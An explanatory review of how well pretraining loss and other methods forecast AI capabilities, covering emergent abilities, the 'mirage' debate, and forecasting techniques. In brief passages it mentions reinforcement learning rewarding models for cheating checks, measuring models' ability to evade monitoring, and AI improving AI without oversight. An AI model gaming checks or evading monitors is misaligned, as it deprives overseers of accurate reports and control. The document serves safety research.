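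Anthropic's loss curve helps a little with the dispute over OpenAI's. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Anthropic used different test text, so quirks of OpenAI's sample probably don't fully explain the faster fall in OpenAI's loss. But if Anthropic was making steady progress in pretraining while OpenAI was not, some of OpenAI's sudden improvement was probably catching up.

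Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit on development, where his aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) without human oversight.

The most basic is that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan compares models' losses with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. A Japanese news page, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), sets out the figures:

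| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A single loss limit of 0.90 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

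A lower loss still seems to help when later training is similar, since GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points and neither was a reasoning model. Raschka's account suggests how this fits with Pachocki's view: pretraining gives a model knowledge, and later training lets it use that knowledge. Loss might then indicate how much knowledge later training can draw on. But GPT-4 already had a loss of 0.91 in 2023, and two years later developers were still getting large gains from models with about the same loss, so if pretraining sets a limit, nobody can determine it from the loss.

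The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a company can game the limit by changing its training mix or the test format, which shifts the measured loss. The third is that companies that can't improve pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so it can also reward cheating well enough to pass the check, whereas a model learning to predict text has no task to cheat at. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build even smarter systems without exceeding the limit. They see this as a reason to add further limits, not to reject this one.

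Anthropic's alternative, according to oaoage, is to use several measures together: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Measuring overall capability would detect gains that loss doesn't reflect. Measuring evasion concerns the danger that Pachocki's milestones are meant to address, and measuring the research speedup is aimed at recursive self-improvement. These measures give less advance warning than loss, which is available during pretraining. A company can't fully test a model's capability or its skill at evading monitors until later training is finished, and AI speeds up research only once researchers are using it.

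### Why the capability indices did not bend

If prediction is as closely tied to intelligence as Pachocki believes, a sharp change in loss should also appear in capability scores. METR found no break at the corresponding time in either Epoch AI's index or its own. On December 5, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested an explanation in a research note, a format METR reviews less thoroughly than its full reports.

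In Techkoll's summary, models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use many output tokens, for example to work through a problem in stages. Log-perplexity measures only the first skill. The indices allow long outputs, so their scores depend on both. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models, so a company could raise its scores for some years mainly by teaching models to use more tokens well, and then mainly by improving prediction.

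Earlier data fit this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures of capability and found that progress on three had sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on those measures, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, so models have less room to benefit from extended work. Epoch AI warns that it had only about a year of data on that test from before reasoning models. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, so the speed-up may have been limited to fewer areas than it appears.

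The forum user nostalgebraist argues, in a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He suspects that both speedups came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, a bend in an index, like a bend in the loss curve, can result from a company catching up on one technique.

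METR's explanation depends on a coincidence. For the total to keep rising at the same rate, gains from using more tokens must have slowed at about the time gains from prediction sped up. This could have happened if OpenAI moved staff and chips from the first to the second, but nothing published so far shows that it did.

### What a falling loss can warn of

If governments had monitored OpenAI's loss since 2022 and treated any unusually fast fall as an alarm, the alarm would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, which added more than 20 points to OpenAI's capability scores. It would have gone off in 2026, some months after February, because a bend in the loss trend is visible only once several models lie beyond it. A model that produced major new mathematics did follow the bend, but nobody could have told from the alarm that the advance would be in mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes the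 AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

A company could measure loss on narrower text, such as held-out virology papers, to see whether a model is getting better at predicting writing on that subject. This still wouldn't show whether the model could guide a novice through a laboratory procedure, and researchers disagree about whether abilities improve as smoothly as loss does.

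A low loss is therefore more useful for prompting an investigation than for deciding its outcome. When a model's loss during training falls below that of every model its developer has tested, the developer has a few weeks' notice that the old test results may no longer apply. It can use that time to prepare evaluations for every danger on its list, since the loss can't rule any of them out.

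## Whether new abilities appear without warning

A falling loss can warn of a particular ability only if the ability improves as the loss falls. In the early 2020s, researchers found tasks where this did not seem to happen. Larger models were steadily better at predicting text, but on these tasks models did no better than chance up to a certain size and did well beyond it. If dangerous abilities appear this way, and nothing measurable changes beforehand, no indicator can give early warning of them.

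*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the standard definition of an emergent ability, which is one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On a graph of score against training compute, the line stays flat near chance and then rises steeply.

A well-known example of an ability that seems to appear suddenly is arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23. Performance on unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian rose sharply at around the same model size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), cites an earlier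 result on three-digit addition, in which models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%.

One of Wei and colleagues' cases shows how failure in smaller models can mislead a forecaster. GPT-3 failed at every size on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. Google then trained a much larger model, PaLM, without the changes they had suggested, and it scored better than chance.

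However, the size at which an ability appears is not fixed. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice as large had not. Fixed compute thresholds go out of date for the same reason.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed instead that the models improve smoothly and the scoring makes the improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer is 10 tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

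| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the first two rows, the model's errors fall by more than half, but its score barely rises above its minimum. Between the second and fourth rows, errors fall by another 1.5 per answer and the score rises by 49 points. The score stays flat for longer when the answers are longer.

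Small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, which makes it look unable to do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. When they still required the whole answer to be right but generated many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. They then produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified every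 image in a set correctly.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" claims that some reported emergent abilities were mirages, not that language models can't have them. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring might hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models got better at predicting the right answer as their size increased, even while their scores stayed near chance. But they added that this didn't let them predict the size at which scores would jump.

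Both papers are now history, since the models they tested are several generations old. The argument they started is still going.

### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists thought the mirage paper had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Berti and colleagues object to counting wrong tokens at all. A model that answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. That is a good reason not to call the model competent at addition, but it matters less for early warning, because a useful indicator only has to move before the ability appears.

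They also point to tasks where performance jumps even when scoring gives partial credit, such as translation between French and English. That example is weaker than it looks because it relies on a score called BLEU. Schaeffer and colleagues show in an appendix that BLEU changes sharply with small changes in the error rate.

The 2024 paper *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* gives evidence of a threshold that is harder to dismiss. It compares scores with pretraining loss instead of model size, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and a Chinese equivalent. Models stay near chance until their loss falls below a certain level, and then they improve. The same threshold appears when the researchers replace right-or-wrong marking with the probability the model gives to the correct answer, or with the Brier score, which adds up the squared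 errors in the probabilities of all the options.

Multiple-choice tests add a complication. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the calculation from a model's loss to its test score, using five model families and twelve tests. The calculation starts with the probability the model gives to the correct answer among everything it could write next. It then divides this by the total probability of the listed options, and awards a mark if the correct option is the most probable of those listed.

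On a set of science questions, the probability that models gave the correct answer rose closely with training compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. Dividing that probability by the total for all the listed options reduced the share to 40%, and marking answers right or wrong reduced it further. These later scores also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 and spreads the other 0.6 evenly over three wrong options, each of those gets 0.2 and the model's answer is marked correct. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option, its answer is marked wrong. A larger model may find both the correct option and a tempting wrong one more plausible, and nobody can tell from the trend in the correct option's probability alone which will be rated higher.

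These shifts don't cancel out when averaged over many questions. They also affect the Brier score, which depends partly on the probabilities of the wrong options, so a turning point in that score is not clear evidence of a sudden change in the model. Still, this result weakens the hope that smooth underlying progress would make abilities easy to forecast, because exam marks are only loosely tied to the quantity that improves smoothly.

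### Filling in the graph with more models

Many of the early graphs had only a few points. An S-shaped curve that rises quickly but smoothly can look like a sudden jump if one model is at the bottom of the curve and the next is at the top.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 public models from 21 families. Because families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, the researchers compared models by their results on standard tests instead of by compute. Three scores that combined these results captured about 97% of the variation in them, and the first, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80%. The researchers then fitted the success rate on a new task as 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x is a weighted sum of the three scores plus a constant.

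"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" used models' scores on standard benchmarks to predict their performance on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, word unscrambling and Persian questions. Performance on all four followed smooth S-curves. Curves fitted only to weaker models, some barely above chance, predicted fairly accurately where stronger models would start to improve sharply. The team published its formulas in May 2024, and as of September they had remained accurate for newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Predictions from training compute alone were much worse.

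This is the best evidence that warning signs precede at least some "emergent" abilities. But these signs are test scores, which exist only after someone has trained a model, and the method works only if weaker models already show a trace of the ability.

Berti and colleagues describe an even larger study of thousands of models from a public leaderboard, which found no sharp jump on any of twelve tests. But pooling so many models could hide jumps. If each family's scores jump at a different model size, the average across families will rise gradually.

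### Luck in training

A third position is that the jumps are real but partly random. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they trained hundreds of models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data. At many sizes, most models had either clearly learned a general method or clearly not learned one, with few in between. As size increased, the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success, while the share of successful runs rose gradually.

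The split remained when the team measured the loss on the worst-predicted token, so the scoring did not cause it. The split also appeared in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The team scrambled its final layers 80 different ways and retrained each copy on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, nearly every copy failed. With 10%, the copies split into two groups, and with more than 20%, they all did about as well as guessing or better. The groups differed mostly in whether a copy had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a modest ability.

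If large models behave the same way, the right forecast is a probability that a given model will have the ability. That probability is hard to estimate because a developer usually trains a leading model once and so sees only one draw from the distribution.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause. They used the Pythia models, which have public snapshots from throughout training, with ten runs at each of five sizes. On the simple task of continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one snapshot and the next. Late in training the snapshots are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1% of the run, which would be about 15 hours in a three-month run. Larger models learned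 the task earlier on average, and some small ones never learned it.

The jump came when the model learned an attention pattern, meaning which earlier tokens to draw on. When the researchers copied the new patterns into the snapshot from just before the jump, the older version could do most of the task. This is evidence against the assumption behind the p^10 calculation, because here the accuracy on a single token jumped. The overall loss can still fall smoothly, because it averages over a vast number of tokens and a model learns different things at different times. However, the models are tiny by current standards, and continuing a sequence is much simpler than planning an attack.

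### When only complete success counts

The mirage result doesn't end the safety worry about unpredictable new abilities, though Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reported Schaeffer's view that it perhaps could. An all-or-nothing score may be a poor way to study how models learn, but harm is often all-or-nothing. A cyberattack that completes only nine of its ten necessary steps fails. The table above applies to attacks as well as to sums if each row gives the chance of completing a step, and people who watch only for complete attacks will see almost nothing until the success rate is climbing fast.

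*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises steadily with scale and an ability appears when the score passes a threshold. The steady rise helps with forecasting only if someone has identified the steps in a task, measures success at each one, and knows what level is dangerous. An examiner sets the threshold for an exam, but the threshold for an attack depends on the defenses, the attacker's skill and how often the attacker can try.

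The last two can move it a long way. With one try, a model needs about 95% reliability per step to complete ten steps more than half the time. If an attacker can make 1,000 independent tries and failures have no consequences, 50% reliability per step gives a 62% chance that at least one try succeeds. At 30% per step the chance is still only 0.6%, so the rise is just as abrupt but starts at a much lower reliability. With a model that is 80% reliable per step, an attacker who gets one try would succeed 38% of the time if they can repair one failed step, and 11% of the time if they can't. An evaluator who knew the per-step reliability exactly could still misjudge how close the danger was.

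### Abilities gained through reinforcement learning

Most of this research concerns pretraining, but much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, where researchers have also found smooth curves. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-curve to the success rate as compute spent on this stage increases, with a slow start, a steep middle and a ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that, for a given amount of reinforcement learning, a lower pretraining loss strongly predicts a better final score. This is consistent with o3 far outscoring GPT-4o at almost the same loss, because the two models had very different amounts of later training.

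The curves can be extrapolated reliably only a short way ahead. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that extrapolations are reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics but vary more in coding and planning, which are closer to what a cyberattack requires.

Some training runs also show real jumps. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports long stretches of almost no success followed by a sudden surge, in models from two families and on tasks that include writing programs to simulate bouncing balls. The score counts only programs that pass every check. Such a score can make gradual progress look sudden, but when it is also the reward in reinforcement learning, it can make the learning itself abrupt, because a model that gets no reward for a nearly correct program has little guidance toward a correct one. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026)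 derives this pattern mathematically for long tasks. At first, the model is rewarded only for lucky guesses, which teach it nothing useful. Once it sometimes succeeds by valid steps, it improves quickly.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. If it only makes them more reliable, an evaluator could find an ability beforehand by letting the pretrained model try many times. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this second view for a small mathematics model. The version without reinforcement learning initially failed 29 school problems that the trained version solved, but it solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each.

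*KARL* (2026) reports the opposite for an agent, whose best result in two attempts after training beat the original model's best in sixteen. Sixteen is fewer than 64, however, and the original might have caught up with more attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes individual steps more reliable, and that these combine into solutions the original model didn't produce. By the p^10 calculation, raising each step from 50% to 90% turns a solution that appears once in a thousand tries into one that appears in a third of them. Whether that counts as a new ability depends largely on the definition, but an evaluator who made only 100 tries before training would probably not have seen the solution.

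*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests that both camps are right about different starting points. If a model sometimes produces full solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it has all the component skills but almost never combines them, training may or may not teach the combination. If it lacks some of the skills, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could reliably do every step but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. They improved substantially after a modest amount of training on worked combinations. Mastery of every step is therefore a warning sign, but it is of little use for predicting when the full ability will appear, since a small change in training can produce it.

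### What remains in dispute

Skeptics have shown that strict scoring, small tests and graphs with few data points produced many of the famous jumps, and that weaker models showed early signs of the ability on several of those tasks. Their opponents have shown that some jumps remain under better measurement, at least in small models and on narrow skills. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, accepts both findings and leaves open which changes in behavior reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. Berti and colleagues side with complexity scientists who would call an ability emergent only if someone can find a new internal mechanism that explains it, regardless of the shape of the graph.

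For early warning, the more important disagreement is whether the sudden learning seen in small models carries over to complex abilities in large ones. An ability that draws on hundreds of small skills might well improve gradually even if a model learns each skill suddenly. But if a model lacks only one of the skills it needs, learning that skill could give it the full ability almost at once. Researchers would have to train a leading model many times with different random seeds to settle this directly, which would be enormously expensive.

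## Predicting an ability before any model shows it

Researchers can try to forecast an ability without first knowing whether large models learn suddenly. They can write down a prediction for a model that doesn't exist yet, train the model, and measure the error. This is much easier if weaker models sometimes succeed, because the forecaster can extend the trend in their scores. If every existing model scores at chance, the trend is flat, and the forecaster has to find another measure that changes before the ability appears.

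### Coding scores before GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early forecast that relied on weaker models' successes. While GPT-4 was still in training, the company predicted how often it would write correct programs for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted the formula

−(average of ln p) = α·C^(−k)

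where p is the share of attempts that solve a given problem, C is training compute, and α and k are constants.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the typical pass rate is 5% at a ten-thousandth of the full compute and 12% at a thousandth. The left-hand side then falls 30%, from 3.0 to 2.1. If it falls another 30% with each of the three remaining tenfold increases in compute, it reaches 0.72 at full compute, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 49%.

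OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It says the forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI doesn't say how large the errors were, so outsiders can't easily check how accurate the forecasts were.

The omission matters because the formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, and zero has no logarithm. OpenAI could fit it only to problems that every smaller model solved at least once in many tries. The method therefore predicted how much better GPT-4 would be at problems smaller models could already sometimes solve.

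The same report describes a trend that reversed on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. OpenAI's earlier models had done worse on the test as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better, so anyone who extrapolated from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline. OpenAI said that predicting future capabilities accurately is important for safety, and that it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before large training runs began.

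### Looking for very rare successes

Giving a model many more tries at each question can reveal a trend among scores that appear to be zero. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, had models answer each question repeatedly until they got one or two answers right, up to a limit of about 100,000 tries. A model that first succeeds on its 20,000th try has an estimated success rate of 1 in 20,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

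They trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of one with 2.4 billion. Their best forecast for HumanEval was 5.987%, and the true score was 5.990%. The same method was less accurate for a second series of models trained on different data, where its forecasts were 3% too high on HumanEval and 19% too high on a puzzle about guessing films from emoji. The forecasts also covered only a small increase in scale. The team increased the training text in proportion to model size, so the largest model took only about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest.

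Some abilities did not follow the formula. On five of eight tests of learning unusual patterns from examples, scores rose faster and faster relative to the formula. On the other three, the smallest models failed even after 100,000 tries. The team considered whether the acceleration came from tasks having many steps, but proved that if each step follows the formula, this should have the opposite effect, because the hardest step increasingly limits the score on the whole task. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a slow-growing one dominates until a faster-growing one overtakes it. A forecaster who fitted a curve to scores from the slow mechanism would have no warning of the change. This explanation fits the scores fairly well, but nobody looked inside the models to check it.

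Very small probabilities also help predict what an existing model will do after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each query's chance of producing a harmful response and found that the highest chances they observed grew predictably with the number of queries. They forecast behaviors, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. This could warn a developer after a small trial and before a wide release, but it doesn't predict what the next model will be able to do.

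### Giving weak models extra help

Repeated tries don't work for multiple-choice tests, where a guess is often right. Researchers can instead help weak models until they score above chance, then estimate how strong a model would have to be to do so without help.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used fine-tuning, which here means extra training on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models rise above chance at an earlier stage of pretraining than untuned ones, and that more examples move this point earlier still. Their method has four steps:

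1. Take snapshots from the training of a small model that still scores near chance, and record the pretraining loss L of each.
2. Fine-tune every snapshot on several different amounts of task data, D, and test the results.
3. Fit the scores with A·max(E(D) − L, 0) + B. Here B is the score at chance, A is how steeply scores rise afterwards, and E(D) is the loss at which they start to rise. The team assumes that E(D) = k·(ln D)^α + c, where k, α and c are constants.
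4. Reduce D to the handful of examples that an ordinary test prompt contains. E(D) is then the predicted loss at which an untuned model will begin to succeed.

They fitted this to a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion, which did gain the abilities. A forecast counted as a success if it was within 0.1 of the true loss. To find out how far ahead the method worked, they repeated it without the most advanced snapshot, then without the top two, three and four.

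| Task | Error using all snapshots | Successes when leaving out 1 to 4 snapshots | Furthest reach, as a multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.041 | 2 of 4 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.022 | 3 of 4 | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 0.064 | 1 of 4 | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 0 of 4 | 1.9 |

All four forecasts succeeded with the full data, but only 6 of 16 did with snapshots missing. Two of the failures were off by more than 2, about as much as the losses themselves. In seven of the ten failures, the method's uncertainty range missed the true value by at least 0.5, so a forecaster would not have known how wrong the estimate was.

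A tolerance of 0.1 is also fairly generous. Snell and colleagues made one forecast for APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.16%. They predicted that scores would start to rise after loss fell by another 0.15, which they estimated would take a model with about 325 billion parameters (likely range 250 to 500 billion). At that scale, an error of 0.1 in loss would mean misjudging the necessary size by a factor of two or three. They couldn't check the forecast because that would require a larger model trained on LLaMA 2's data.

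If better methods are worth a sixfold increase in compute each year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, a forecast that reaches 4.3-fold ahead in compute would give about 10 months of warning, and one that reaches 1.9-fold ahead would give about 4 months. These lead times would be shorter if developers also spent more on training.

If fine-tuning on a few hundred examples gives a weak model a dangerous ability, that result is itself a warning, because anyone who has the model's weights and suitable data can do the same without waiting for a stronger model.

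A newer method forecasts much further ahead by giving models hints. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence their choice of each token. They found that scores rise smoothly with the amount of help, and that extra help improves scores much as extra compute does. For example, one model might need 60% of the solution to get half the questions right, while a model with ten times the compute needs 40%. If the pattern continues, a model with a thousand times the compute of the first will get half of them right without help.

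On GSM8K, the team used models trained with at most 10^20 operations, which solved no more than about 2% of the problems without hints. From these models, the team predicted the score of a model trained with 10^23 operations to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the scores without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three mathematics and general knowledge tests, using hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

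To achieve the thousandfold reach, the team trained most of the small models three times with different random seeds and averaged the scores. With one seed each, forecasts from this series of models were off by an average of 10.2 points instead of 3.3. The researchers also excluded from their main results any case where no model in a family ever succeeded without help, so these results don't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appeared. They suggest replaying part of a successful attempt as a hint for agents, which could suit simulated cyberattacks, but they have not tried hints on safety tests.

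### How often test scores follow a trend

Scores on many tests remain irregular even after models rise above chance, when forecasting should be easier. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 tests from an earlier study. Scores on only 18 of them, or 39%, closely followed a simple curve as pretraining loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, showed no clear trend, were very noisy, or followed an S-curve.

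The 39% probably understates the share of tests that can be forecast, because S-curves count as failures here. Ruan and colleagues used such curves to predict several abilities successfully.

The trends also change easily with the details of the experiment. In one study, scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell as models improved, while in another they followed a clean curve. The studies differed in model design and the number of answer choices per question, among other details. In a separate comparison, Lourie and colleagues found that measuring loss on code instead of web pages could reverse which training data seemed to give better results.

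Under more consistent conditions, forecasts can be quite accurate. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted scores for training runs up to 6.7 times larger than those it used, with an average error below 3 points. It fitted its curves only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) predicted the scores of the open model OLMo 2 32B from small models that together took 0.45% of its compute. The predictions were within 3 points on the steadier tests but less accurate on science questions.

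Some forecasts from small models fail because the models were poorly tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models with many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model). They could not see a scaling law for loss when they tried 16 combinations for each model size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings, so an irregular trend may come from a badly tuned small model.

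Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, dropped the assumption that every test follows the same kind of curve. They trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, on 9,504 records of how a model's score on a test changed during training. NeuNeu uses the scores from the first 20% of a new run to predict the rest, so in a 100-day run it could give up to 80 days' notice. It also receives the probabilities the model assigns to about 256,000 words of sample text, because the average loss doesn't show which words the model has become better at predicting.

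Over 66 tests, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-curve, even though the S-curve used the true future loss. NeuNeu's 80% prediction intervals contained the true score 77.6% of the time. It correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score 76.6% of the time.

Scores often vary little among these models, most of which are small, so an error of two points is less impressive than it sounds. On MMLU, ignoring the new run and guessing the average score of earlier ones would have given an error of 3.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the S-curve and 2.0 for NeuNeu. About 90% of NeuNeu's advantage came from using a flexible network and the history of scores, so it would probably struggle with an ability that stays at chance for the first fifth of training. The researchers also tested it only on multiple-choice tasks, not on tasks such as writing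 a program or carrying out an attack.

### Warnings from inside a training run

A developer that can inspect a model during training may get a warning before any score changes. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* tests this on very small language models and measures lead time and false alarms together. Gunner Levi Howe did the work alone on one consumer graphics card.

Howe studied the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the model should predict B. The model first needs an attention pattern that links each token to the one before it, so that its record of B includes the fact that B followed A. Howe used the strength of this pattern as the warning signal. This choice fits the experiments in which Baherwani and colleagues gave older snapshots an ability by copying attention patterns into them.

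Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seed. The models gained the ability after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The attention pattern passed its threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the training it took to gain the ability. Howe compared this signal with an alarm triggered when the training loss fell below a certain level, using the best level chosen with hindsight. The two signals were equally good at predicting which models would learn sooner (the rank correlation was 0.977 for each), but the loss alarm gave a median of only 50 steps' notice.

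To measure false alarms, Howe trained ten models on text without the repeated sequences, so they could not learn the ability. The attention pattern raised no false alarms, but these models never formed it because it would not have helped them predict their text.

Howe therefore designed a harder language, in which the next token depended partly on the previous one. The attention pattern now helped with ordinary prediction. It formed in all ten models that had no way to learn to continue a repeated sequence, so when used alone as a warning sign, it gave ten false alarms.

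Howe fixed this by also requiring a small early improvement in the ability itself, measured at the same moment. That signal was also unreliable alone, giving brief false alarms in two of ten other runs. The combination raised no false alarms in the ten blocked runs and gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice in runs where the ability appeared. The combination works because the two signals fail for different reasons. In the blocked models, the attention pattern forms because it helps with something else, but the ability does not improve. In the other runs, a brief improvement in the ability doesn't set off an alarm unless the attention pattern has formed too.

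Across all 33 blocked runs, the appropriate signal for each language raised no false alarms, though that is still a small sample.

The length of the notice depended on how Howe trained the models. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and the ability about 2.3 times as long, so forecasting the ability 975 steps after the alarm would have been more than 1,000 steps too early. Halving the amount of text per training step had a similar effect. It worked better to forecast the ability at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, which for an alarm at step 5,000 is around step 5,950. Howe found this ratio after seeing the data, but then tested it on five new models trained with another learning rate, and the ability appeared within the predicted range in all five.

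Howe also checked public snapshots of larger models from three families and found that the attention pattern came first in all of them. But each of those models has only one public training run, so they can't be used to test whether the method predicts differences between runs. A company training a leading model has much the same problem, and it also has no blocked runs for measuring false alarms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions two other known precursors, which come before factual knowledge and grammar. Howe acknowledges that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor.

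### What a forecaster has to know in advance

Each of these methods starts with a named ability and some way to measure it. A good forecast of HumanEval scores doesn't show when a model will be able to find security flaws, even though both involve code. The methods can't forecast a danger that nobody has thought of or has a test for, because they have no score to predict.

While every model still fails at a task, forecasting with Snell and colleagues' method requires training examples, and forecasting with hints requires worked solutions. For a biological weapon, producing either would mean writing down the knowledge that the forecaster wants to keep from spreading. Using a harmless task that requires similar skills would be safer, but the forecaster would have to assume that models gain the dangerous ability at about the same time as the harmless one.

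Most of these studies also tested their methods on abilities that eventually appeared, so they can show how far off a forecast was, but not how often the method would warn of an ability that never appears. Howe's blocked runs are the exception, and they changed the result considerably, because the attention pattern had looked faultless until the harder language.

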